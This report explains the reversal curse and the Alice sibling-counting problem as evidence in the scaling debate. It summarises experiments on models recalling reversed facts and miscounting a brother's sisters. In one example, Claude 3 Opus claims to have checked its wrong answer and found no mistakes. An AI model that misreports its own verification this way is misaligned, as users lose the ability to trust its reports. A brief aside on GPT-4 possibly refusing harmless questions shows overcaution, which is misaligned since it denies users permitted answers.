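# The reversal curse and other simple generalization failures cited against scaling

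## What scaling is said to achieve, and two ways a model can know a fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For most of the past decade, developers improved these models mainly by scaling, which means using more adjustable numbers inside the model, more training text and more computing power for training. Some researchers expect that enough scaling will lead to machines with general intelligence. Others doubt it, and part of their evidence is that models with excellent exam results got seemingly trivial questions wrong. Two kinds of question have drawn most of the attention. One asks for a fact in the reverse of the order in which the model learned it, and the other asks how many sisters a girl's brother has.

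### A fact in the weights and a fact in the prompt

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that developers train them to predict each next piece of text from the text before it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example "the cat jumped on the", after which some words are much more likely than others. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on a large part of the internet. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually followed. A probability of one in two gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its average loss on text it has never trained on.

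The model is a network of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual order of training, which starts with weeks or months of pre-training on an enormous and varied body of text. Next comes finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images, to improve the model at a particular task. Finetuning changes the weights in the same way as pre-training. After training, someone writes a question or an instruction, called the prompt, and the model continues from it without changing its weights.

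*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". If this sentence is in the training text, training adjusts the model's weights so that "the first woman to travel to space" becomes a more likely continuation of "Valentina Tereshkova was". The model can't look the sentence up later, because all that remains of it is a slight change spread over a great many weights. "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" is a forward question, since it follows the order in which the model learned the fact. "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" is a reversed question, and the sentence gave the model no practice at producing the name after the description.

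Now suppose the user copies the same sentence into the prompt and writes the question underneath. The model can answer even if its weights hold nothing about Tereshkova. The whole sentence is available while the model computes its answer, and its attention mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input relevant to the next word, can find the name anywhere in the sentence. Order makes little difference in this case. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, easily inferred "B is A" from an "A is B" in its prompt.

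So "the model knows that Tereshkova was first" can mean two things, and the reversal curse concerns only facts in the weights. Berglund and colleagues define it through probabilities. Write *d* for the description, *n* for the right name and *n_r* for a name drawn at random. A model trained on "*n* is *d*" suffers from the curse if

P(*n* | *d*) is no higher than P(*n_r* | *d*).

Under the definition of the reversal curse, the model has learned nothing about the reversed direction, so the right name is no more likely than a random one. A wrong answer alone doesn't show this, because a model might have learned something about the reversed direction and still rank another name first.

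Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training text said about a real cosmonaut, or in which order it stated a given fact. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a person and finetuning a model on sentences that always put the name first. They can then be sure that the model was never trained on the fact in the reverse order.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

In its weak form the scaling claim is about loss and nothing else. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand weights to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law. For a model with *N* weights and ample data they fitted

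L(*N*) = (*N_c* / *N*)^0.076

where *N_c* is a constant that depends on details such as how one cuts text into pieces. Doubling the model multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Improvement is dependable, then, but expensive: on this formula, halving the loss through size alone takes a model roughly nine thousand times as large. The exponent for data was 0.095, and for computation, spent as efficiently as possible, 0.050. Size and data also have to grow together. An eightfold larger model needed about five times as much text if it was not to lose ground.

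Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in these curves over more than six orders of magnitude, though they pointed out that the curves must flatten before loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes that limit in the law, as a floor plus a shrinking power-law term. It also treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope differs between experimental regimes. With those cautions, the weak claim is well supported. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the same pattern in vision and audio as well as language, and engineers rely on it when they plan a training run.

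Nothing in it mentions intelligence. That is the business of the strong claim, on which continued scaling leads to general intelligence. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, gave it a well-known statement: once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. (Gwern also speaks of a "weak scaling hypothesis", but means by it the view that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece and then enlarge each piece. That is a different thing from the weak claim about loss.)

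Gwern argued that better prediction should bring intelligence with it. In training, a model learns letter frequencies first, then spelling, then which words tend to occur together, then grammar, and each stage lowers the loss by less than the one before. Avoiding the remaining errors, such as writing that ice cream in a freezer will melt or forgetting that a character has died, takes some grasp of the world. Gwern estimated that humans have a loss of about 0.7 bits per character and that models were more than 0.4 bits worse. A model that closed the gap would predict text as well as a person does, in any conversation or examination, and Gwern saw no sense in which such a model could fail to understand. Gwern acknowledged that there might not be enough text in the world, or that a model might keep learning surface facts and never learn to reason, but concluded from GPT-3 that these worries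 had been mistaken.

One of Gwern's examples supports sceptics of scaling nearly as well as it supports believers. Suppose a model chooses at random between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman named Janelle. Readers would easily notice the mistake, yet fixing it completely would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. To a believer, this shows how much understanding lies in the last small improvements. But it also means that the average loss can fall a long way while an obvious failure remains, because the failure barely affects the average. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote the dispute as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic likewise argues that what matters is whether the scaling curves correspond to progress towards generality. When the believer cites rising scores on standard tests, the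 sceptic answers that those tests mostly reward memory, and brings up a reversed question about the film actor Tom Cruise and his mother.

Another reason the argument turned to particular failures is that the strong claim may be hard to refute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin formulate it somewhat more modestly, as the thesis that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that even this version cannot be falsified, because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. If someone points to something a model cannot do, a defender can reply that the next model will do it. If they are right, a single bad answer is weak evidence against the strong claim. A failure that persists as models grow is stronger evidence, as is a good explanation of why it should persist.

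Both claims originally concerned computation used for training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, are the main example. This can also be called scaling, but Kaplan's curves do not describe it, and if writing out the steps removes a fault, the improvement did not come from size.

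### What "general intelligence" means here

People use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for very different things, and a failure that would disqualify a system under one definition may not matter under another. This report uses the definition proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), under which an AI qualifies if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* divides cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human testing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. On-the-spot reasoning, storing new information in long-term memory, and retrieving it are three of the ten.

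The definition has two advantages here. It requires breadth, so brilliance at mathematics does not make up for a bad memory. And people on different sides helped write it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a rival framework, "Levels of AGI", that grades depth of performance separately from breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the well-educated adult as a precise standard of comparison but complains that the definition never settles whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. That omission matters little for failures that appear in answers to direct questions. Well-educated adults also forget names and slip on easy sums, so matching them does not require perfection.

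### Why a trivial failure attracts attention

A model generalizes when it uses what it learned from its training cases to handle new ones. It fails to generalize when it gets some cases right and others wrong although one rule covers them all. If a model can say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, but cannot name the first woman in space when asked, it may well have failed to generalize. A model that never encountered Tereshkova in training simply lacks the information.

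Failures on hard problems are difficult to interpret. If a model cannot prove a theorem, the theorem may be beyond it for now, and a somewhat better model might succeed. That explanation does not work for a trivial problem, and a model that fails one while succeeding on harder material raises doubts about what its exam results measured. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple problem for reasons like these. Earlier reports of odd mistakes were often anecdotal. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and rewording the question or trying again often fixed the mistake, so nobody could tell a deep deficit from a minor one. A short, unambiguous problem with small numbers leaves fewer alternative explanations for a failure. Researchers can also change the numbers while keeping the structure and difficulty the same, and a model that has the rule should do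 equally well on every version.

A weakness in this reasoning is that "trivial" means trivial for people, and a task that is easy for people may not be easy for a system that learned by predicting text.

### The older argument

Critics had expected trouble of this kind for decades. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind through networks of simple units with weighted connections, from which today's language models descend. They observed that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. More generally, anyone who can think that *a* stands in some relation *R* to *b* can think that *b* stands in *R* to *a*. They contrasted this with learning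 a language from a phrase book, where a learner can master any entry without the rest, which is never how real speakers know a language. They were willing to bet that animals' abilities are systematic too. They would have found it strange if an animal could be taught to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but never one of a triangle larger than a square.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. They concluded that minds must work with structured, sentence-like representations, and that a network could at most be the hardware on which such a system runs. Network builders responded with models. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and says it had generally been unclear whether they met the challenge.

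The systematicity argument resembles the reversal problem but is not the same. Systematicity is about being able to have both thoughts, whether or not one implies the other. For example, that one person loves another does not imply that the love is returned. In the reversal problem, "A is B" does imply "B is A" when "is" expresses identity. A model that fails a reversed question may have no difficulty with the reversed sentence once someone writes it down, but it fails to infer that sentence from the one it learned.

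Marcus (2003) came closer to that step in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The chapter gives four training examples in which the output repeats the input (1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000), then asks what the output should be for 1111. People say 1111. They have grasped a relation between variables, "the output equals the input", which holds for any input. A simple network that Marcus trained on inputs ending in 0 generally answered 1110.

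This happens because back-propagation, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit where the connection starts. If the input unit for the last digit is always 0, the connections leading out of it never change. Back-propagation also adjusts the weights into each output unit according to that unit's own error, so what the network learns about the first three digits does not carry over to the fourth. Marcus grants that 1110 is consistent with the training data. The last digit was 0 in every example, and the network extended that regularity rather than the one people see.

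Marcus also applied the point to family relations. Anyone who hears that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon knows that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil. An early network model of family trees needed a new unit for each new person, and training on other people taught the network nothing about that unit. By Marcus's analysis, the network therefore could not draw the inference. His example is very nearly a reversed question of the kind put to GPT-4 more than twenty years later.

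Marcus limited his criticism to networks that spread a variable over many units and learn by back-propagation, and to their behavior outside the region covered by their training examples. He held that some networks can represent rules over variables and that certain designs must. In 2023 he maintained that the same limit applies to models with billions of weights, but the simulations could not establish this because they used very small networks.

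### Two test cases

Two experiments brought the old dispute to language models. Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The fact is in the weights, and answering the question requires recalling it in the reverse order.

Nezhurina and colleagues test models with the Alice problem, which gives the needed facts about a family in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to have them stored. In one version, Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is 7, Alice's six sisters and Alice herself. With *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. To answer correctly, the model has to notice that Alice is a girl and count her.

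## The 2023 experiments on reversed facts

Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in September 2023 and presented their paper the following year at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Two of them had noticed the effect during an earlier project. The team studied it in three experiments, on invented people, real celebrities and instructions, and most of their evidence comes from the first.

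### Invented people

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write names and descriptions for fictitious celebrities, then paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the random pairing kept the facts from conflicting with or repeating anything in the models' pre-training text. There were three groups of 30 facts. In the first, every training sentence put the name before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). In the second, the description came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The experimenters never tested the models on this group, but included it so that a model could learn the general pattern that such facts appear in both orders.

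Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model generalize from a fact. All 30 kept the same order. The third group had 60 sentences for each fact, which brought the total to 3,600 short training documents. Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on them in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, with three runs per size. They tested each fact with ten prompts whose wording was new to the model, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The largest model scored as follows.

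| Order in training | Forward questions correct | Reversed questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model guessing at random from a group of 30 names would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so the reversed scores are no better than chance. The 50 per cent score is partly due to the marking, since a long description is harder to match word for word than a name. After description-first training, the model produced the right name almost every time, but when it had learned the name first and had to produce it from the description, it never succeeded.

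The formal definition of the curse requires the right name to be no more likely than a random one, so wrong answers alone do not meet it. For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues therefore averaged the log-probability of each right name over ten prompts and did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. This gave them two sets of 30 numbers for each of the twelve finetuned models. They compared the averages of the two sets with a paired t-test and the distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In one run of the smallest model, for example, the averages were −10.69 for the right name and −10.54 for the random one, which both correspond to a probability of two or three in a hundred thousand.

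Thirty facts are not many, and a small gain could escape tests of this size. But the numbers don't even lean towards a gain. In eleven of the twelve runs the right name was on average slightly *less* likely than the random one, and that includes the run with the lowest p-value, 0.07. (All the runs used the same facts, so eleven out of twelve is less striking than it looks.)

Model size made no difference either. The largest model had 500 times as many weights as the smallest but came no closer to the reversed answers. Such a persistent failure would count against the strong claim for scaling, at least as far as the number of weights goes. The comparison doesn't show what happens when the training text grows as well, because models of all four sizes learned the invented facts from the same few thousand sentences.

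### Attempts to make it work

Berglund and colleagues tried hard to rule out bad training as the cause of the negative result. The paraphrases and the group of facts given in both orders were already meant to help with this. They also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model, and 12 on a 7-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama-1 family. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero in all of these runs.

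The researchers then enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per group and 100 wordings per fact, about 40,000 documents in all, and finetuned the smallest GPT-3 model on it in a single run. For description-first facts, the model answered 99.9 per cent of forward questions and none of the reversed ones correctly. For name-first facts, its forward score fell to 9.8 per cent, perhaps because the more varied wordings made an exact match less likely, and its reversed score was again zero.

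The researchers also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short string of artificial input placed before the text. They used one fact about Daphne Barrington in 30 wordings. If the Llama model had linked the description back to the fact, it should have predicted the reversed sentence better after the right description than after an unrelated one. Over ten runs, its loss was nearly the same in both cases.

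Berglund and colleagues admit that their failed attempts don't rule out the possibility that some untried way of training might work. They did show that the obvious remedies had no effect on the models of the time.

### The same facts in the prompt

In a control that has shaped the argument ever since, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the same names and descriptions without finetuning it on them. Each prompt gave three worked examples, then stated a fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100 per cent in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67 per cent in one of them.

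So even a model with 350 million weights could get from "A is B" to "B is A" when the sentence was in its prompt. This control rules out the explanations that the questions were too hard to understand, that the names were too strange to produce, or that the models were unable to reverse statements in general. But the models could not reverse a statement that they had only learned in training. A critic can take this as a sign that training fails to store facts in a usable form. An optimist can point out that the models can make the inference, and that the problem lies in retrieving the fact from the weights.

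### Celebrities and their parents

The second experiment tested whether the effect occurs in a leading commercial model with real facts. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their mothers and fathers were. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs. In the best-known failure, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

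This became the most quoted part of the paper, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment. Berglund and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training text rarely mentioned the parent before the celebrity, which would make this an instance of the curse, but they could not check because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the text contained. Tom Cruise is also far better known than Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so the two questions differ in more than their order.

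The two percentages are not directly comparable either. The 79 per cent is a share of all the questions about parents, whereas the 33 per cent is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied in the forward direction, so its forward score on those pairs is necessarily 100 per cent. This selection ensures that GPT-4 had each fact in some form, but it also guarantees a gap unless every reversed answer is correct.

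Berglund and colleagues scored the reversed question leniently. Because many parents have several children, GPT-4 might correctly name a brother or sister of the celebrity, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. The exact success rate is somewhat uncertain. They give 33 per cent in the text but 28 per cent beside their chart, and they warn that a slightly different prompt might raise it.

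OpenAI may have finetuned GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which may have led it to refuse some harmless questions. Berglund and colleagues therefore put the questions to Llama-1 models that hadn't been finetuned this way. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation, though it may have made GPT-4 look worse than it was.

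### Instructions in reverse

In the third experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained models on instructions rather than facts about people. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One dataset gave the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), and the other gave the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that a model could learn how the instructions worked. They tested the models on the other 100 pairs.

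Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered more than 80 per cent of the test questions correctly after training on question-first instructions, but less than 7 per cent after training on answer-first instructions. Even those few correct answers were probably chance, because many of the answers were related in meaning and a model could sometimes produce the right one by repeating another. After a thousand demonstrations, the models still had not learned to apply an answer-first instruction that came without its own demonstration.

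### Evidence from other methods

The controlled experiments used finetuning, which Berglund and colleagues chose to save money. This is a limitation because pre-training might store facts more flexibly.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) appeared within days of the first paper. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They also trained the models to answer reversed questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain day in a certain town, and tested them on the other half. In some runs the models learned the biographies before the questions, and in others they learned both together.

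Accuracy on the second half was close to zero, even on the easiest version of the task, which gave the model all of a person's details and asked only for a first name. Using five differently worded biographies per person, with shuffled sentences and the full name at the start of each one, did not help. Using a dataset 50 times as large together with a model 5.5 times as large did not help either. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name later in the biographies, so that some of the details came before it. They note that this meant the question was no longer reversed.

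This result fills a gap left by the finetuning experiments. The models had practised reversed questions on 50,000 people, so they could have learned what kind of answer was expected, but they still could not answer such questions about anyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative language models cannot search their knowledge in reverse, whatever their size. That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because their largest models were tiny compared with GPT-3 and the biographies were far more uniform than ordinary text.

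Allen-Zhu and Li also tried GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, since they did not control GPT-4's training. The task also differs from reversing a fact, because no sentence in a novel implies the one before it. GPT-4 could produce the preceding verse of the Bible by writing down the number of the given verse, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts on the internet print numbers both before and after a verse.

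A month before the reversal curse was named, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto had found it by a different method. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of a given output. They studied pre-trained models with up to 52 billion weights. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", they looked for the training texts that most increased the probability of the continuation "George Washington". In these texts, the phrase about the first president consistently came before the name.

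To test this, Grosse and colleagues made up a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Sentences that mentioned the office before Pfaff strongly influenced the model's ability to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", while sentences in the opposite order had much less influence. Deleting the office from these reversed sentences and leaving only the name did not change their influence, so what little they had evidently came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the fact about him. Grosse and colleagues got the same result with an invented chemical substance.

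The effect extended to translation. When the task was to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly gave the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence by a factor of ten or more. The drop in their printed example is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin without the English scored 0.020, so the English added hardly anything when it came second. They caution that the method approximates the effect of small changes around a model's final weights, and that a model might learn to generalize across word orders through larger changes that the approximation misses.

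A third line of evidence comes from model editing, which changes a single fact by altering a model's weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) noted that its edits worked in only one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" needed separate edits. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to test this in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, and later extended it to newer models. After an 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model was edited with the best method, it correctly recalled 98.45 per cent of the edited facts in the forward direction and 0.88 per cent in reverse. When they put the new fact in the prompt instead, the model correctly answered 51.78 per cent of the reversed questions. That is much lower than GPT-3's near-perfect score on invented people, probably because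 these facts were deliberately false (Paris as the capital of England, for example) and the model had to set aside what it had learned.

Edits are artificial, so an edit's failure to carry over need not mean that ordinary training fails in the same way. Berglund and colleagues consider this evidence circumstantial. But the other methods have different weaknesses. Finetuning is not pre-training, the biographies were synthetic, and influence functions are approximate. No single flaw could account for all the results.

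### "The apple is red"

Berglund and colleagues called the curse a basic failure of logical deduction, arguing that "B is A" follows from "A is B". Some readers objected that in English it often doesn't. "The apple is red" does not entail "red is the apple", because "is" here gives the apple a property that many other things share. A model that reversed every sentence of this form would write nonsense and predict ordinary text less well.

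Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) take the objection further in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, arguing that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible even when they look symmetrical. Saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness makes a different point from saying that a physical illness is the same as a mental illness. "Night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests something relentless. Because models learn from such language, Weissweiler and colleagues do not find it very surprising that the models don't treat statements as symmetrical. They do allow that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible.

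The first experiment tested this kind of knowledge. Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person. If Uriah Hawthorne is *the* composer of "Abyssal Melodies", then the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, and the question "Who composed it?" has one right answer. "Is" expresses identity here, unlike in "the apple is red", so the apple example doesn't count against reversing the sentence.

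Later authors dropped the word "is" from the definition. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) starts from a relation *R* that holds between *a* and *b*, and its inverse *R*⁻¹, which holds between *b* and *a*. If *R* is "wrote", then *R*⁻¹ is "was written by". A model shows the curse if it handles *aRb* well but has trouble with *bR*⁻¹*a*. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, add that a test is valid only if the learned fact supports the answer to the reversed question. Otherwise the test may reward a model for reversing statements it shouldn't reverse.

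Even a valid inverse can have more than one right answer, and Xu and colleagues designed their benchmark with this in mind. A model that has learned that Apple developed the iPhone should be able to say who developed the iPhone. But if a model has learned that Kafka wrote *The Trial* and is asked what Kafka wrote, *The Castle* is an equally good answer. For relations like the second, they ask only whether a given statement is true. By that standard, the questions about celebrities' parents were poorly suited to open answers, which is why Berglund and colleagues had to ask each one ten times.

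The objection also fits badly with the control. If finetuned models did not reverse the facts because it was unclear whether "is" expressed identity, the same ambiguity should have caused failures when the sentence was in the prompt, but there they reversed it almost without error. The instruction experiment did not depend on the word "is".

Part of the objection still holds, because developers train language models to predict what people write, and a model could in principle have drawn the right conclusion without giving it as an answer. Berglund and colleagues concede this, but they have a second argument that does not rely on logic. People vary the order in which they mention things. A text that says Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may well later mention "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". So after training on a fact in one order, a good predictor of text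 should assign the other order at least a slightly higher probability than before. The models' probabilities showed no sign of this increase.

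## The Alice problem: counting a brother's sisters

In the experiments on reversed facts, models that could not recall a fact from their weights had little trouble using it once it was in the prompt. The Alice problem gives all the facts in the prompt, in one short sentence, yet most models of early 2024 got it wrong. Marianna Nezhurina found the problem and studied it with Lucia Cipolina-Kun, Mehdi Cherti and Jenia Jitsev, all at the open-research group LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Their preprint came out in June 2024. The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026 and added more models and recalculated the averages.

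### The sister who goes uncounted

If Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, all with the same parents, each brother has 7 sisters, because Alice is one of them. The usual wrong answer is 6, the number of sisters Alice has. Nezhurina and colleagues give an example from Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, in which Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother. The model correctly wrote that the brother belongs to the same family as Alice and that all of Alice's sisters are also his sisters. It then left out Alice herself and concluded that he has 4 sisters, the same number as she does, instead of 5. The researchers had told it to check its solution for mistakes, and it wrote that it had done so and found none.

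In another trial, with three brothers and three sisters, the same model first counted only the three sisters, then corrected itself by adding Alice and gave the right answer, 4. So it could take the missing step, but not reliably. Meta's Llama 3 70B made a different error. Given four brothers and one sister, it treated the one sister as Alice and answered 1.

### Four families and three kinds of prompt

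Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four variations, with no number above 7 so that the families stayed believable.

| Opening sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Alice has 3 brothers and she also has 6 sisters. | 7 |
| Alice has 2 sisters and she also has 4 brothers. | 3 |
| Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother. | 5 |
| Alice has 4 brothers and she also has 1 sister. | 2 |

Each variation appeared in three types of prompt. The standard prompt called for a solution and a final answer in a fixed format. The thinking prompt added instructions to think carefully and double-check. The restricted prompt allowed only the answer.

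A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers therefore ran every combination of model, variation and prompt type at least 30 times. The standard error of a success rate is at most about 9 percentage points with 30 trials and about 6 with 60, the number they used in many of the tests. Chance can't explain the difference between a success rate near 0 and one near 1.

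### The averages

Across the four variations and the standard and thinking prompts, GPT-4o averaged 58.9 per cent correct, Claude 3 Opus 50.7 per cent and GPT-4 48.0 per cent. No other model in this comparison reached 40 per cent, and many never gave a correct answer. The models tested date from 2023 and the first half of 2024. Some later ones, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o1-preview, scored far higher on the original problem.

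Including the restricted prompts raises GPT-4o's score to 65 per cent and lowers Claude 3 Opus's to 43 and GPT-4's to 37. GPT-4o apparently did better when it had to answer immediately than when it could work through the problem first, so a lack of room to reason does not explain its errors.

The scores look stranger beside the same models' results on GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems.

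| Model | GSM8K | Alice problem, all prompt types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.0% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.8% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.0% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.3% | 1% |
| Command R+ | 70.7% | 0% |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model gained 36 points on GSM8K and lost 25 on the Alice problem. In their preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues estimate that a model could get about 10 per cent right by guessing a small number, so they treat any score at or below that as no better than guessing.

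Model size mattered here, unlike in the experiments on reversed facts. The researchers compared models within two series, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 to 405 billion). The smallest models scored close to zero, and the larger ones averaged higher. But the larger models' success still depended heavily on which family of children the problem described.

### Why the swings matter more than the averages

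GPT-4 was right 48 per cent of the time on average, but with all three types of prompt it almost never solved the version with 4 sisters and 1 brother, and almost always solved the one with 4 brothers and 1 sister. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely between versions.

Nezhurina and colleagues give these swings more weight than the averages because a low average has many possible explanations. A model might not understand what a brother's sister is, or might be bad at adding. But all four variations require the same steps, so a fault of that kind should affect them all about equally, whereas GPT-4's results differed from one variation to the next.

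An average also depends on which variations the researchers chose. A fifth variation resembling the one with 4 brothers and 1 sister would probably have raised GPT-4's score without any change in the model. Llama 2 7B was the best of the small models, but its average of 13 per cent came almost entirely from a single variation. Scores can't vary much between variations for models that fail nearly every time, so this evidence comes from the stronger models.

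Two further tests in the preprint support the point. In one, Nezhurina and colleagues added "Alice is female", which the pronoun "she" had already made clear. Average scores rose, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B improved on every variation, but scores still varied widely between variations. GPT-4o was now almost always right about the families with 4 brothers but did much worse on the other two. In the other, they added 60 to every number, so that Alice had, for example, 63 brothers and 66 sisters. Most models' averages fell, and the stronger models again did well on some variations and badly on others.

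### Three easier questions

To find out whether some basic skill was missing, the researchers wrote three control questions about similar families. They chose the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2, and ran each variation 60 times.

The answer to "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" is *N*, the number of brothers in the opening sentence. A model that answers correctly can evidently read the sentence and make sense of a phrase like "Alice's sister". But the question is a weak control, because a correct answer doesn't show that the model considered the family from the sister's point of view. A model that merely repeats the number next to "brothers" will always be right, and doing the same with "sisters" produces the usual wrong answer to the Alice problem.

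"How many siblings does Alice have?" requires adding the two numbers, *N* + *M*. This question rules out trouble with reading the numbers or with simple addition.

The most informative control is "How many girls are there in total?" Its answer is *M* + 1, as in the Alice problem, and a model has to infer from "she" that Alice is a girl and count her along with her sisters. Two of the four sentences, those with 2 sisters and 4 brothers and with 4 sisters and 1 brother, are word for word the same as in the Alice problem. The arithmetic and the answer are also the same for these families, so only the question differs.

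Most models scored close to 100 per cent on all three questions, and the strong swings in scores mostly disappeared. Even Command R+, which had never solved the Alice problem, did well. This is good evidence that the models could parse the sentence, add, and recognise Alice as a girl.

NuminaMath-7B, which had won a competition for AI models in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, was an exception. It scored close to zero on the Alice problem and much better on the controls, but its results for the total number of girls still varied strongly with the numbers in the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues count this as further evidence of poor generalization. It also means that this control did not work for NuminaMath-7B, because the model could not reliably count the girls.

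The other models' remaining difficulty is the step from "the girls in this family" to "the sisters of a boy in this family", who are the same people. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models had all the necessary skills but failed to recognise the structure of the problem. The controls are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a narrower weakness in switching from Alice's point of view to her brother's.

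### Confident explanations and majority votes

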